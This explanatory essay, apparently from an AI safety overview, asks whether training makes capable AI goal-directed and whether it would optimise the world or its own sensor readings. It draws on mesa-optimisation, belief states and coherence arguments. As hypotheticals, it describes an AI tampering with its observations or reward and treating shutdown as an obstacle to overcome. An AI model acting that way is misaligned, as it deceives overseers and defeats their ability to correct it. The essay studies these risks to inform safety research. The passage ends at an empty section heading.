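# Why a capable AI might be a goal-directed optimiser, and whether it would optimise the world or its own sensor inputs

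## What does it mean for an AI to optimise something?

Optimisation means looking for whatever scores best on some measure, as a delivery company does when it compares routes to find the shortest. An AI system is an optimiser if it selects actions because it predicts they will score well on some objective. Many arguments about how advanced AI would behave rest on the assumption that a sufficiently capable system will be an optimiser. One such argument is that it would resist shutdown, because a system that is off cannot achieve its objective.

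That assumption is open to dispute. Even where it holds, the objective could score plans by the sensor data they will produce or by the state in which they will leave the world. A clean-looking camera image and a clean room usually go together, but a system that optimises hard for one may neglect the other.

### Actions, observations and hidden states

The usual way to describe a system such as a cleaning robot with a camera is to divide time into steps. At each step the robot takes an action, *a*, such as driving forward or starting its brush, and receives an observation, *o*, which in this case is a camera image. The sequence of actions and observations up to step *t* is the history, *h* = (*a*₁, *o*₁, …, *a*ₜ, *o*ₜ). A policy is a rule that turns the history into the next action. It may be a short hand-written program or a neural network with billions of parameters, and the definition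 doesn't require it to involve a goal.

The history does not include the floor itself. The state of the world, *s*, covers everything that affects what happens next, including where the dust and the robot are and whether something blocks the lens. The robot never receives *s*, only observations that depend on it. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) illustrates the difficulty with a robot that navigates an office building by what it can see from each hallway intersection. Different places look alike, and the robot's movements sometimes fail. If its policy used only the latest observation, the robot would do the same thing in every place that looked the same.

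To do better, the robot needs memory and a world model, which is an internal representation of its environment that it uses to predict the results of its actions. In the framework of Kaelbling and colleagues, the model gives the probability of each next state given the current state and the action, and the probability of each observation given the resulting state. The robot can use these probabilities to maintain a belief state, which assigns a probability, written here as P(*s* | *h*), to each possible state *s* of the world given the history *h*.

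Their worked example has four squares in a row, with a goal on square 3. The other three squares look identical. A move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes the opposite way, and a robot that runs into the end of the row stays put. The robot is equally likely to start on square 1, 2 or 4, so each has probability 0.333. It moves east and does not see the goal. If it had started on square 2, it would probably have reached the goal, so that starting point is now much less likely. The probabilities for its current position are 0.100 for square 1, 0.450 for square 2 and 0.450 for square 4. After it moves east again and still does not see the goal, the probability that it is on square 4 rises to 0.736. The robot received the same image both times, but it now has a fairly good idea of where it is because it combined the images with a record of its own actions.

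A belief state computed this way contains all the information the history provides about the present state. Real systems rarely keep an explicit list of probabilities, but *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) also counts the internal state of a recurrent neural network (one that carries information from step to step) as a belief state.

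### Utility and reward

A utility function, *u*, assigns a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. An agent that maximises expected utility works out which outcomes each available action might lead to and how probable they are, then takes the action with the highest average utility, weighted by those probabilities. In *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2012), the outcomes are histories, and *u* gives each one a number between 0 and 1.

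Reward, which is easy to confuse with utility, is the number that a training process or an environment assigns to behaviour as a score. If the system receives that number, it does so through the same channel as its other inputs, so Hibbard splits each observation into ordinary sensor data and a reward. In that formalism, a reinforcement-learning agent is one whose utility for a history is the latest reward in it. But a system can also learn from rewards it never receives as input, because the training process can use them to adjust a network's parameters.

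### Being optimised and being an optimiser

Every trained neural network is a product of optimisation, because a learning algorithm repeatedly adjusts its parameters to improve its score on the training task. But the network need not optimise anything itself. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a bottle cap. The cap reliably keeps water in the bottle, but it runs no procedure for doing so. The optimiser was the person who looked through possible designs and chose that one. Similarly, an image classifier generally does its task without optimising anything itself.

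Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimiser if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score highly on an objective represented inside it. The learning algorithm is an optimiser because it searches this way through possible parameter settings. The network it produces may also be an optimiser, which they call a mesa-optimiser, and its objective may differ from the learning algorithm's. They compare this to evolution, which selected both plants and humans for reproductive success. Plants mostly carry out fixed responses, while humans make plans, which for some people include not having children.

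Some writers use the word more broadly. The LessWrong essay *introduction to optimization* counts a ball rolling into a basin as optimisation and treats agents as one special kind of optimiser. That is reasonable for a general theory, but a ball does not choose its path by predicting what will happen, and prediction matters if the worry is that a system might foresee an obstacle and plan around it. The narrower sense, however, depends on a system's internal structure, which is hard to inspect, and Hubinger and colleagues concede that no general and precise definition of "optimiser" exists. Behaviour alone cannot show whether a system is an optimiser, because one can describe even a brick as perfectly maximising the objective of doing whatever a brick does.

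### Search and habit

Two systems can behave identically while only one of them searches. The essay *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* compares two noughts-and-crosses players. One reads the rules, works through the possible continuations and picks the best move. The other looks up its move in a giant table. If the table is good, they play the same game. If the rules are then reversed so that three in a row loses, the searching player still plays perfectly, but the table still gives moves that make three in a row.

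Behaviour is goal-directed when it keeps steering towards an outcome as circumstances change, and the reversed rules test for this. Search often produces such behaviour, but either can occur without the other. Few people would say that a program has a real goal if it just searches its options for one whose name begins with "A". Humans pursue goals although, according to the essay, the brain has no built-in goal for choosing actions.

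Researchers have found both search and habit in trained networks. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) set three conditions for planning: the system forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts under their influence. They examined a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and a careless push can make the level unsolvable. Nobody had built a planner or an explicit world model into the network. Simple classifiers trained on its internal activity could predict which way it would push each box. The researchers saw routes form, run into an obstacle and give way to longer ones, and when they altered the internal plan, the network's moves changed to match. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) partly reverse-engineered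 a Sokoban network and identified some of its planning mechanisms. The network extends paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Negative values at obstacles spread back along a blocked path and erase its last few steps, which lets an alternative emerge.

The evidence from chess is more mixed. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, showed that the network that proposes moves for the engine Leela Chess Zero represents future moves internally and relies on them in some positions. A simple classifier could predict the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy in positions where the network found a single best line. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, then looked at which move each layer of the same network would choose if it were the last. They collected 8,648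 puzzles in which the winning move ranked first in some middle layer but not in the final output. The look-ahead was working normally in these positions, but a learned preference for safe play in the late layers displaced the winning move, which was often a sacrifice. When the researchers pushed the network's activity against that preference, the network recovered 71.7% of the lost solutions.

So the question of whether a network is an optimiser does not always have a yes-or-no answer. The chess network computes the consequences of its moves, but in thousands of positions habit still determines which move it plays.

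Language models are harder to classify, since most of what they do is produce the next word. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) set two conditions for saying that a model plans without writing the plan out. The model must have an internal representation of a later word that causes it to produce that word, and the same representation must shape the preceding words so that the later word fits. Their simplest case is the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is …", where a model planning to write "accountant" has to write "an" rather than "a" first. Of the five small open models they examined internally, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, only the largest did this consistently. Suppressing its "accountant" features made "an" less likely. In rhyming couplets, the models often chose a rhyme in advance but seldom chose the earlier words in the line to lead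 to it. This is planning over a few words, and it is weak evidence about whether a much larger model working on a task for hours selects its actions by their expected results.

### One robot, two objectives

Suppose the cleaning robot is an optimiser in the full sense, and 40% of the floor is dusty. The robot compares two plans. If it cleans, 5% of the floor will be dusty and the camera will show 5%. If it covers the camera lens, 40% of the floor will still be dusty but the camera will show 0%. The utility function is 1 minus the dusty fraction.

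| Plan | Dust on the floor | Dust in the image | Score by the camera | Score by the modelled floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 5% | 5% | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Cover the lens | 40% | 0% | 1.00 | 0.60 |

An observation-based objective, *u*(*o*), measures the dust visible in the image, so covering the lens scores higher than cleaning. Cleaning scores higher under a model-based objective, *u*(*s*), which measures the dust on the floor as the world model represents it.

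The robot uses the same world model in both cases and correctly predicts all four percentages. It needs the model to foresee that a covered lens will produce a spotless image. The cases differ only in which number goes into *u*. A model-based objective therefore differs from model-based reinforcement learning, in which a system plans with a model but may well be planning for high readings.

The blank image does not mislead the world model, because the history includes the robot's actions, among them covering the lens. The model predicts a dust-free image from a covered lens whatever the floor is like, so the image is no evidence about the floor and the belief state stays at 40%. Hibbard, who proposed objectives of this kind for agents that learn their own world models, stresses that these objectives must draw on actions as well as observations. He gives his dogs as an example. He can't see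 them, but he is confident that they are resting in the kitchen, and he cares about how they are, not about what he can currently see.

When the robot is unsure of the state, it averages over the possibilities:

expected utility = Σₛ P(*s* | *h*) · *u*(*s*)

It scores a plan by averaging the scores of the states that could follow, weighted by the probabilities its model predicts. If there is a 10% chance that the brush will jam and leave the floor as it is, cleaning scores 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 0.915, still well above the 0.60 for covering the lens.

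If a chip computes the reward from the camera image and the robot maximises the reward it receives, the robot's objective is still observation-based. Everitt and colleagues distinguish the observed reward, which reaches the agent, from the intended reward, which tracks the task. With the robot's lens covered, the observed reward is 1.00 and the intended reward is 0.60. In one of their simulated worlds, an agent that should collect diamonds can add fake diamonds to its own view. The extreme case in the theoretical literature is the delusion box, an imagined device that lets an agent replace its observations with any it chooses.

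### Two readings of "optimising the world model"

The claim that the robot with the model-based objective "optimises its world model" is ambiguous. It can mean that the robot takes actions that its present model predicts will put the world in a good state, or that it acts so that its future model will represent the world as being in a good state.

Covering the lens scores 0.60 under both meanings, because the future model will still include the covered lens and put the dust at 40%. The scores differ for a plan to edit the map in the robot's memory so that every patch of floor is marked clean. The present model predicts that the floor will stay 40% dusty and that the map will show no dust. The plan therefore scores 0.60 if the robot goes by what its present model predicts about the floor, but it scores 1.00 and beats cleaning if the robot goes by what its future model will show. Everitt and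 colleagues distinguish the two meanings by attaching a time to the model, and the agents they define score future states with the model held at the time of choosing.

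## Why would training for difficult tasks produce a goal-directed AI?

The cleaning robot in the example was defined as an optimiser, but developers cannot make a neural network an optimiser by definition. They choose a task and a training method, and the learning algorithm produces whatever network scores well. Any reason to expect that network to be goal-directed therefore has to come from the task or the training.

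The usual reason given is that some tasks seem so hard that a system could do them reliably only by steering towards a result. These are often the tasks that people most want AI to do. This reasoning has several overlapping versions, which rest on different premises and don't all reach the same conclusion.

### Problems judged by their results

A plumber has fixed a sink if the sink works afterwards, whatever the plumber did to it. The simplest argument generalises from cases like this:

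1. People judge the solutions to many problems by their consequences.
2. If such a problem is hard enough, a system does better on it by choosing its steps for their expected consequences.
3. Training favours systems that do better.
4. Training on hard enough problems will therefore tend to produce systems that choose their steps for their expected consequences.

The second premise doesn't hold for every problem. You can multiply two large numbers by following a procedure, without planning. But planning also helps with some problems that don't involve changing the world. A formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is valid or invalid regardless of its effects, yet mathematicians plan constantly when looking for one. They consider which lines of thought are likely to be fruitful, and whether it would help to write something down or talk to a colleague. An AI prover might not need notes or colleagues,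 but on a hard theorem it would still have to choose which lines of thought to pursue.

The prover's goal, if it has one, is about proofs. The argument needs two more steps to reach goals about the world, and people who make it are much less confident of them. One is that general problem-solving methods tend to model the real world. A system has an advantage if it works out where its training problems come from. For example, the right caption for a photograph depends on how people describe things. Knowing which problems are likely to come up also helps a network make good use of its limited number of parameters. This step is weakest for well-specified problems such as proofs, where the right answer doesn't depend on who is asking.

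The other step is the openly speculative claim that a system that models the world may come to have goals about it. Animals bred to solve puzzles would want things other than solved puzzles. Training might likewise produce an AI mathematician that pursues some abstract goal, such as keeping its options open, in the world as well as in its proofs. Such a network would probably do worse on the training problems than one that aimed only to solve them, but it might be simpler and so easier for training to find. The comparison with animals is loose, because training selects networks much more directly for their performance on the problems.

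Neither step is necessary if the task is itself in the world. A robot that washes dishes well has to bring about clean dishes.

One objection is that a research AI might optimise only within its research problem, as a chess engine does within its game. A chess engine chooses its moves for their consequences and plays extremely well, but it does nothing to stop its owner from switching it off. Developers might get a research AI to work the same way by rewarding it for outputs with scientific merit and ignoring what happens after it delivers them.

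The reply is that the engine behaves this way only because its search is limited to board positions. Suppose a programmer added a state in which the owner has switched the engine off, and a move that prevents this. Even a simple search algorithm would choose that move when necessary, because an engine that is off cannot win. An AI that plans experiments has to model laboratories, budgets and its own computing time, so its model already includes states and moves of this kind.

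How much this matters depends on the research. AI systems have proved some very hard theorems and, as far as outsiders can tell, did so without pursuing anything outside the mathematics. That is good evidence that difficulty alone does not lead to goals about the world, at least when a checker can confirm the answer. Curing cancer is different, because success means a treatment that removes the cancer and leaves the patient unharmed. Developers could still reward the AI for proposals that reviewers rate highly, without waiting to see what the treatment does. The task would then be more like chess, but the AI would be rewarded for whatever convinces reviewers.

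### Steering past obstacles

A second argument is that reliably finishing a long task requires goal-directed behaviour. Designing a new aircraft takes years, and during that time suppliers fail, parts turn out to be too heavy, and other problems arise that nobody can list in advance. A system that switched to a different target whenever it met a problem would rarely finish, so one that reliably finishes must keep returning to the same target, which is goal-directed behaviour by definition.

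Some people call this "wanting" in a behavioural sense, which implies nothing about feelings. Nobody thinks a kitchen blender wants to blend apples. But if it tipped out the oranges someone had put in it, moved to the fruit bowl and filled itself with apples, the word "want" would start to seem useful.

A network that stores the desired result can work out a response to each obstacle as it appears. In principle, a network could instead succeed by storing a response to every possible obstacle, but this would be much less efficient. For long projects the list would be endless, and the network would have no response to an obstacle that wasn't on it.

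The argument is close to a tautology, as its defenders admit, because it is hard to imagine an AI completing long projects in an unpredictable world without steering towards some outcome. But the argument doesn't show which outcome the AI will steer towards. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success, yet humans pursue other things. Similarly, an AI could succeed in training by pursuing things that only correlated with success there. Such an AI could treat an attempt to shut it down as another obstacle to overcome.

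Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares also argue, in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that people can reason about advanced AI as though it had desires. *Computers Don't Want* (2025), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, questions whether anyone should reason this way, though its author has no doubt that an AI bent on destroying humanity could succeed. If "wanting" refers only to behaviour, testing can settle the question.

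### Does the goal have to be permanent?

A harder objection is that a capable AI, even if it pursues goals, need not have just one. In 2022 the blogger nostalgebraist asked on LessWrong, in *why assume agis will optimize for fixed goals*, why so many writers assume that an advanced AI would have a single final goal that never changes. They seem to picture a "wrapper", an outermost loop with a fixed goal that directs everything else the system can do.

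Humans don't appear to have a wrapper. They plan and reason in many parts of their lives, their goals change, and they often welcome the change. They also became far more capable than other apes without acquiring a wrapper. In nostalgebraist's view, an AI with a wrapper would inevitably be hard to align, while an AI more like a human might be morally uncertain and open to persuasion.

One common answer is that an agent with a fixed goal will protect it. Gandhi would refuse a pill that turned him into a killer, because he doesn't want anyone to die. nostalgebraist accepts this but points out that it explains only why such an agent would last, not why one would form.

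Several people who answered the question tried to fill this gap. One compares an agent with changing goals to Alice, who turns into a werewolf at every full moon. The human Alice has reason to chain up the werewolf or find a cure. If neither side can win, both do better by compromising than by continually undoing each other's work. Either way, the agent's goals become more stable. Another disputes that a learning system has a single final goal, and describes its goals as a range of values that depend on the situation and keep developing. In this account, new values must be reconciled with old ones through something like moral philosophy.

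The werewolf story assumes that each Alice can already plan against the other and alter her own mind. It may well describe a very capable AI, but it gives little evidence about what training would produce first. A separate argument for consistency rests on money pumps, which are series of trades that drain money from an agent whose preferences conflict.

The argument from obstacles does not support a wrapper, because success at a long task requires only goals that last as long as the task. An engineer who spends two years on a bridge has to keep coming back to it until it is finished, but can then move on to something else. Temporary goals still raise some of the usual worries, since money and computing power are useful for almost any goal.

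### Why people might build agents anyway

Even if capable AI could do without goals, people might build goal-directed AI because they want help with their own goals. If an AI is much more capable than its user, the user does best by handing over most of the decisions, and the AI then has to work towards what the user wants. Goal-directed systems can also find solutions that nobody would have thought of, as the Go program AlphaGo did with its famous 37th move. The standard aim of reinforcement learning, to maximise total reward, describes a goal-directed agent. So unless developers have a good alternative, they will probably build agents with goals.

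This argument is a forecast about people, and it can be right even if intelligence doesn't require goals. But people want the human and the AI to achieve something together, and the AI alone may not need a goal for that. A person could decide each morning what the AI should do that day, so that it never plans more than a day ahead. A very capable system might still be dangerous when planning for a single day, but it would not be pursuing a long-term goal.

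An AI could also learn to reason as humans do and then reason for longer than any human has time to. Such an AI might still have goals, because predicting what a goal-directed person would do in a new situation may require much the same planning. However, if it imitates whatever its user is currently trying to do, and changes what it is doing when the user does, it has no reason to defend any particular goal.

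Reinforcement learning also gives less support to the case for goal-directed AI than its stated aim suggests. Training happens in episodes, and the reward for one episode doesn't depend on what happens in the next. This is a reason to expect goals that last no longer than an episode, although an episode can be long. To train an AI chief executive directly, developers would need to let it run companies for years, many times over. They might avoid this by training it on shorter stretches of the job, if what it learns from them carries over to the whole. Sceptics in the late 2010s added that reinforcement-learning agents mostly repeated behaviour that had worked before, which fairly described the systems of the time but is weak evidence about later ones.

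The most developed alternative to building agents is to offer AI as a set of separate services. Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2018) argues that early ideas about advanced AI were extrapolated from human thought, because there was little real AI to study, and that the systems people have built since are a better guide. *Book Review*, a Slate Star Codex blog post about his longer report, gives the example of a superintelligent Google Translate that might know hundreds of languages and handle multilingual puns with ease but would still be a translation app.

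Drexler extends this to large projects in *The Resource Frame* (2026), a revision of his November 2025 essay *Why AI Systems Don’t Want Anything*. Some models would draw up alternative plans, which would be documents and not commitments. Others would help people compare the plans. Once people had chosen one, further systems would carry out specific parts of it with limited authority and resources, while others checked the results. He points out that large human organisations already work this way, and argues that smarter models would improve every part of the arrangement.

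If an AI hands people one step of its plan at a time, waiting for them slows the work, and nobody sees where the whole plan is going. If it hands over a complete plan, the plan has to cover every contingency, which is impractical unless the plan is itself a program that makes decisions as it runs. Competing companies and armed forces will be tempted to remove the human steps.

Drexler says that the arrangement reduces risk without eliminating it. He also puts the burden of proof on people who think that all sufficiently capable AI will be dangerously autonomous, since a single workable alternative would refute them. He is right about that universal claim, but the argument from demand is more modest. It concerns what people will build, so a safe design refutes it only if people choose to use that design.

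### When training finds a search procedure

The arguments so far are mostly about behaviour, but Hubinger and colleagues ask what would make a learning algorithm produce a network that searches for good actions internally. They start from the idea that training can find good behaviour in advance and store it in the network as habits, or the network can work it out when it meets a particular situation.

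They measure this work in bits, where one bit is enough to halve the set of options still under consideration. Suppose there are *N* kinds of situation, each of which requires completely different behaviour, and training can supply *P* bits in total. Let *x* be the number of bits of search that the network does for itself in each situation, and *f*(*x*) the number of bits that training must spend to build a network capable of this. Training divides what is left among the *N* situations, so the total for each one is

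(*P* − *f*(*x*)) / *N* + *x*

For example, suppose *P* is 1,000, each bit of search ability requires 10 bits of training, and the network can search with at most 50 bits.

| Kinds of situation | Bits per situation, habits only | Bits per situation, with 50 bits of search |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,000 / 5 = 200 | 500 / 5 + 50 = 150 |
| 100 | 1,000 / 100 = 10 | 500 / 100 + 50 = 55 |

Habits are better with five kinds of situation, but search is much better with a hundred, because training only has to build the search procedure once and the network can use it in all of them. With *N* kinds of situation, one more bit of search is worth building if it takes fewer than *N* bits of training. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model. They assume that habits learned for one situation don't help in another, and that building a search procedure takes the same amount of training however varied the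 situations are.

Search can also be a compact way to store complicated behaviour. A route through a long maze takes many instructions, but a program that finds its way through any maze can be short. If training strongly favours simple solutions, it might produce the general program even if there is only one maze in the training data. Hubinger and colleagues discuss several other conditions as well:

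| Feature | Makes learned search more likely | Makes it less likely |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Varied details with a common structure | A narrow, restricted task |
| Time and memory | The network can store intermediate results | Training penalises slow computation |
| People | The task involves predicting human decisions | The task doesn't require a model of people |
| Network | Large, and able to express many algorithms | A table with a separate entry for each input |
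| Path of training | A partly built search procedure already helps | Search helps only when most of it is in place |

The table includes a row about people because humans often plan, and a network that can predict their planning may be able to use the same mechanisms to make its own plans. The last row matters because training usually makes small improvements, so it may never reach a search procedure that is useless until it is nearly complete.

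In 2019, developers spent far more computation on training networks than on running them, so Hubinger and colleagues expected networks to rely mostly on habits rather than search. A language model that writes out its reasoning before answering can store intermediate results and has more time to search. The Sokoban network that Bush and colleagues studied shows that training can produce a planner that nobody designed, but the chess network shows that habits may still override planning.

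### Selection without survival

Drexler's essays challenge the picture of AI that often goes with these arguments. People expect intelligent systems to look after themselves, he says, because every intelligence they knew before AI came from evolution. Evolution selects whole organisms, and all of an organism's abilities exist because they helped its ancestors survive and reproduce.

In AI development, training keeps parameters that reduce errors on a task, and developers keep designs and data that lead to useful systems. Neither process selects for the survival of individual systems. Many copies of a system can share what each one learns and run only when someone needs them, so knowledge persists although no individual copy does. Drexler compares this to the breeding of domestic animals and says that it leads by default to "responsive agency", meaning systems that apply their intelligence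 when someone gives them a task or a role.

Drexler allows for exceptions. Language models learn from text by people who want to live and to gain power, and can reproduce the patterns in that text when the context calls for them. Reinforcement learning can also produce goal-directed behaviour, though he argues that the rewards are only adjustments to parameters. Training a system to win a game doesn't train it to want to play often, or at all. He treats these as risks that depend on particular design choices, which developers can change. He worries more about systems that become very good at giving people what they appear to want.

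This is a good reason to doubt that AI will have a basic drive to survive, but the arguments from difficult tasks don't assume one. An AI that plans ahead has a reason to stay switched on until its project is finished, even if training never rewarded survival. Drexler accepts that this follows for systems that act on final goals, but he disputes that capable systems have to act on final goals. The training method makes a large difference to whether they do.

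### Training on the next step

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word of a text (strictly, the next token, which may be part of a word). The network assigns a probability to each possible next word, and the training algorithm adjusts the network's parameters to raise the probability of the word that actually came next. This training penalises a network that gives up accuracy now to make later predictions easier. It therefore selects against manipulating the world to make it more predictable, which is an old worry about AI that only makes predictions.

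Suppose a network could give the right word a probability of 0.9 but gives it 0.6 as part of a longer plan. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability, so it rises from 0.11 to 0.51, and the algorithm adjusts the network away from whatever caused the increase. Nothing later offsets the higher penalty, because the rest of the text already exists and the prediction cannot change it.

Such a network can still look ahead. For example, anticipating "accountant" helps it predict "an" in the sentence about the accountant. This planning makes the present prediction more accurate, so training reinforces it. A simple network that optimises over short periods might also optimise over long ones, even though this makes its predictions somewhat less accurate. That is speculative, and enough training on short-term accuracy might remove the long-term optimisation.

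People often want long-term results, which limits the usefulness of a system that looks only one step ahead. They would have to break a long problem into short ones themselves, which is a large part of solving it.

### A predictor without goals

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to make capable AI that only predicts. This "Scientist AI" would develop theories to explain its data and answer questions with probabilities. The system could help human scientists, check the actions that AI agents propose, and support research on how to build more capable AI safely.

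*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) argues that ordinary language models are not a safe starting point for a disinterested predictor, because a model that learns to continue human text may also learn to imitate human drives. The researchers therefore change the training data. If someone writes that a drug works, the data record only that this person made the claim. The system treats whether the drug works as unknown and estimates the probability from all the evidence. Statements recorded as fact come from sources such as measurements and proofs. The system can then learn that people pursue goals without learning to talk as if it had goals itself.

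They also require training to be "consequence-invariant", meaning that no training signal may depend on what happens when people use the predictions. The system learns from a fixed set of data, and developers choose between versions of it by how well they perform on that data. If a prediction affects the world, the result can become an ordinary observation in a future system's training data, but it cannot reward the current system. The system may predict the effects of its own answers, but training gives it no reason to prefer one effect to another.

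When people use the system, a separate program decides whether to release each answer. It uses the predictor to estimate the probability of a specified harm with and without the answer, then compares the log-odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)). If the probability of harm is 2% with the answer and 1% without it, the difference is about 0.70, so a program with a threshold of 0.5 would withhold the answer. *AI Safety* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for agents, in which the predictor forecasts the likely consequences of a proposed action, such as installing a software patch.

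Two objections apply to any predictor of this kind. Accurate prediction might itself become a goal that the system pursues by steering the world, or training might happen to produce an internal optimiser with some other goal. Bengio and colleagues answer both by asking how likely training is to produce a dangerous predictor. They prove that, under their assumptions,

P(dangerous predictor) ≤ *C* · *R*

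They group predictors by their score on the training objective. *R* is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and *C* is the most by which training can multiply that fraction. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. They expect *R* to be tiny because serious harm would require the predictor to underestimate danger in a coordinated way across many questions, and *C* to be small because nothing in the training rewards that pattern.

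The result is only as reliable as these two estimates, and no one has measured either for a real system. Hubinger and colleagues' argument about compact search procedures is a reason for caution. If one small mechanism inside the network can produce many coordinated errors, dangerous predictors may be more common than they would be if each error were a separate coincidence. Bengio and colleagues reply that an internal optimiser would have to show up in the system's explanations or cause a pattern of errors that training penalises. They also say that their estimate of *R* could fail if training penalises the dangerous errors only slightly, and they propose tests for whether training favours such errors.

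This safety argument is for a design that nobody has completed yet. Bengio and colleagues specify what the program that prepares the data must achieve, but not how it works. Their guarantee also doesn't cover agents that other people build on top of the predictor. Even so, they describe in detail how a system could be very good at predicting goal-directed behaviour without being goal-directed itself. If a project requires action, the goals would be in the surrounding program, where people can read them.

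### Where the arguments apply

The argument that training would produce a goal-directed AI is strongest for long, real-world tasks that people can describe only by the result they want. Running a drug-development programme is an example, since nobody can write down the steps beforehand and much of the work is dealing with surprises. The argument is much weaker for translation or computer-checkable proofs. A system may plan intensively on such a task, but it has little reason to have goals about anything else.

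The method of training matters as much as the task. Reinforcement learning that rewards results at the end of long, varied episodes directly favours systems that keep steering towards those results, whereas training to predict the next word of existing text does not. Many language models go through next-word prediction first and reinforcement learning afterwards, so the reassurance from next-word prediction applies only to the first stage. OpenAI, for example, trained InstructGPT, an early assistant, to predict text and then used reinforcement learning from human feedback to make its answers more useful.

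Even for long tasks and reinforcement learning, the arguments give good reason to expect an AI to persist for the length of a task, and only some reason to expect internal search if the tasks are varied enough. This falls short of the permanent optimiser in many AI risk scenarios. An AI trained on month-long projects might pursue each one relentlessly and then drop it. But the arguments don't rule out that it would learn a broader goal that all the projects happened to serve.

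## Do consistency arguments show that a capable AI will maximise a utility function?

An older argument for expecting capable AI to be an optimiser applies regardless of the task or training method. In papers from 2007 and 2008, Steve Omohundro argued that an agent is liable to lose resources for no benefit unless its choices maximise the expected value of some utility function. Eliezer Yudkowsky later developed the argument. A capable agent would presumably stop wasting things it values, so it would come to behave like an expected-utility maximiser whatever its designers intended. People call this the coherence argument, because an agent is "coherent" if its preferences fit together well enough for a utility function to describe them.

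Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, divides the argument into three claims. The first is that any agent that doesn't maximise expected utility could be led through a series of trades to a sure loss. The second is that a capable AI will not be open to this. The third is that knowing that an AI maximises expected utility helps to predict its behaviour. Bales rejects all three, although he thinks weaker versions are worth developing. Even the full argument would show only that the AI chooses as if it were calculating expected utilities, not that it searches through plans internally.

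### Paying to go round in a circle

*Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) illustrates such a series of trades, or money pump, with an academic in 1955 choosing between three contracts. Contract A is a full professorship at $5,000, B is an associate professorship at $5,500, and C is an assistant professorship at $6,000. The academic prefers A to B and B to C, because the prestige of the higher rank is worth more to them than an extra $500. But an extra $1,000 is worth more to them than the prestige, so they prefer C to A.

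The dean will swap one contract for another if the academic pays a bribe. Each bribe is $20 in Gustafsson's story, but suppose it is $1 and the academic starts with $10.

| Offer | Why the academic accepts | Contract held afterwards | Money left |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | | A | $10 |
| Swap A for C | Prefers C to A | C | $9 |
| Swap C for B | Prefers B to C | B | $8 |
| Swap B for A | Prefers A to B | A | $7 |

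The academic holds the first contract again and is $3 poorer, and the dean can start over.

An academic who knew about all three offers in advance could avoid this loss by paying for C and stopping there. They would foresee paying to swap B for A at the end, so accepting B would mean ending up with A and less money, which they would consider worse than keeping C.

However, the dean can get round this by changing the offers. The dean first asks for $1 to end the meeting and leave the academic with A. If the academic refuses, the dean will offer a free swap of A for B, and if they refuse that, a free swap of A for C. The academic knows that they would accept C at the last offer, so the middle offer is a choice between B and C, and they would take B. The opening offer is therefore a choice between A for $1 and B for nothing. As long as A is worth at least $1 more to them than B, they pay $1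 to keep A, which they could have kept for free by refusing all three offers.

Cyclic preferences are therefore a real weakness, even in an agent that plans ahead. But an agent can avoid cycles without maximising expected utility.

### What the theorem requires

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern studied an agent's preferences between lotteries, which assign a probability to each possible outcome. They proved that these preferences match a ranking by the expected value of some utility function if and only if the preferences satisfy four axioms.

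| Axiom | In plain words | Is there a money pump for it? |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is exactly indifferent | Yes, but its assumptions are in dispute |
| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C | Yes for cycles; the pump for the full axiom assumes completeness |
| Independence | If the agent prefers A to B, it also prefers a 50% chance of A to a 50% chance of B when the other 50% is the same | Yes, but it assumes completeness |
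| Continuity | If A is better than B and B is better than C, the agent would swap B for a gamble between A and C if C were unlikely enough, but not if C were likely enough | No |

Transitivity requires more than the absence of cycles. Suppose a coffee drinker cares only about taste. They cannot taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, so they are indifferent between the options in each pair, but they prefer three lumps to one. These preferences are not transitive, even though they contain no cycle for the dean to exploit.

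An agent that violates continuity might refuse any risk of C, however small. It would pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk, and also to avoid a 0.001% risk. This is not a sure loss, though it may seem foolish, because the penny reduces the risk of C. Bales suggests that a capable AI could behave this way if it gave infinite weight to preventing an infinite amount of suffering. A fraudster might promise such an AI an infinite benefit in return for £100, but the AI would consider whether the fraudster was lying and whether it could put the £100 to better use.

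A similar argument applies to beliefs. Suppose a forecaster gives rain a probability of 60%, but the average of the probabilities it expects to give after seeing more evidence is 35%. A bookmaker can then offer it a series of bets that each look fair when it accepts them but together guarantee a loss. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (2026) shows that, under a limit on the forecaster's liability, the largest guaranteed loss is *D* / (1 + *D*) of its wealth, where *D* measures the distance between the two sets of probabilities. Here *D* is 0.25, so the guaranteed loss is at most 0.25 / 1.25, or 20%. This is a good reason to expect capable systems to have fairly consistent beliefs, but it doesn't show that they will have preferences. A predictor with no goals, such as the one Bengio and colleagues propose, would need consistent probabilities too.

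### Preferences with gaps

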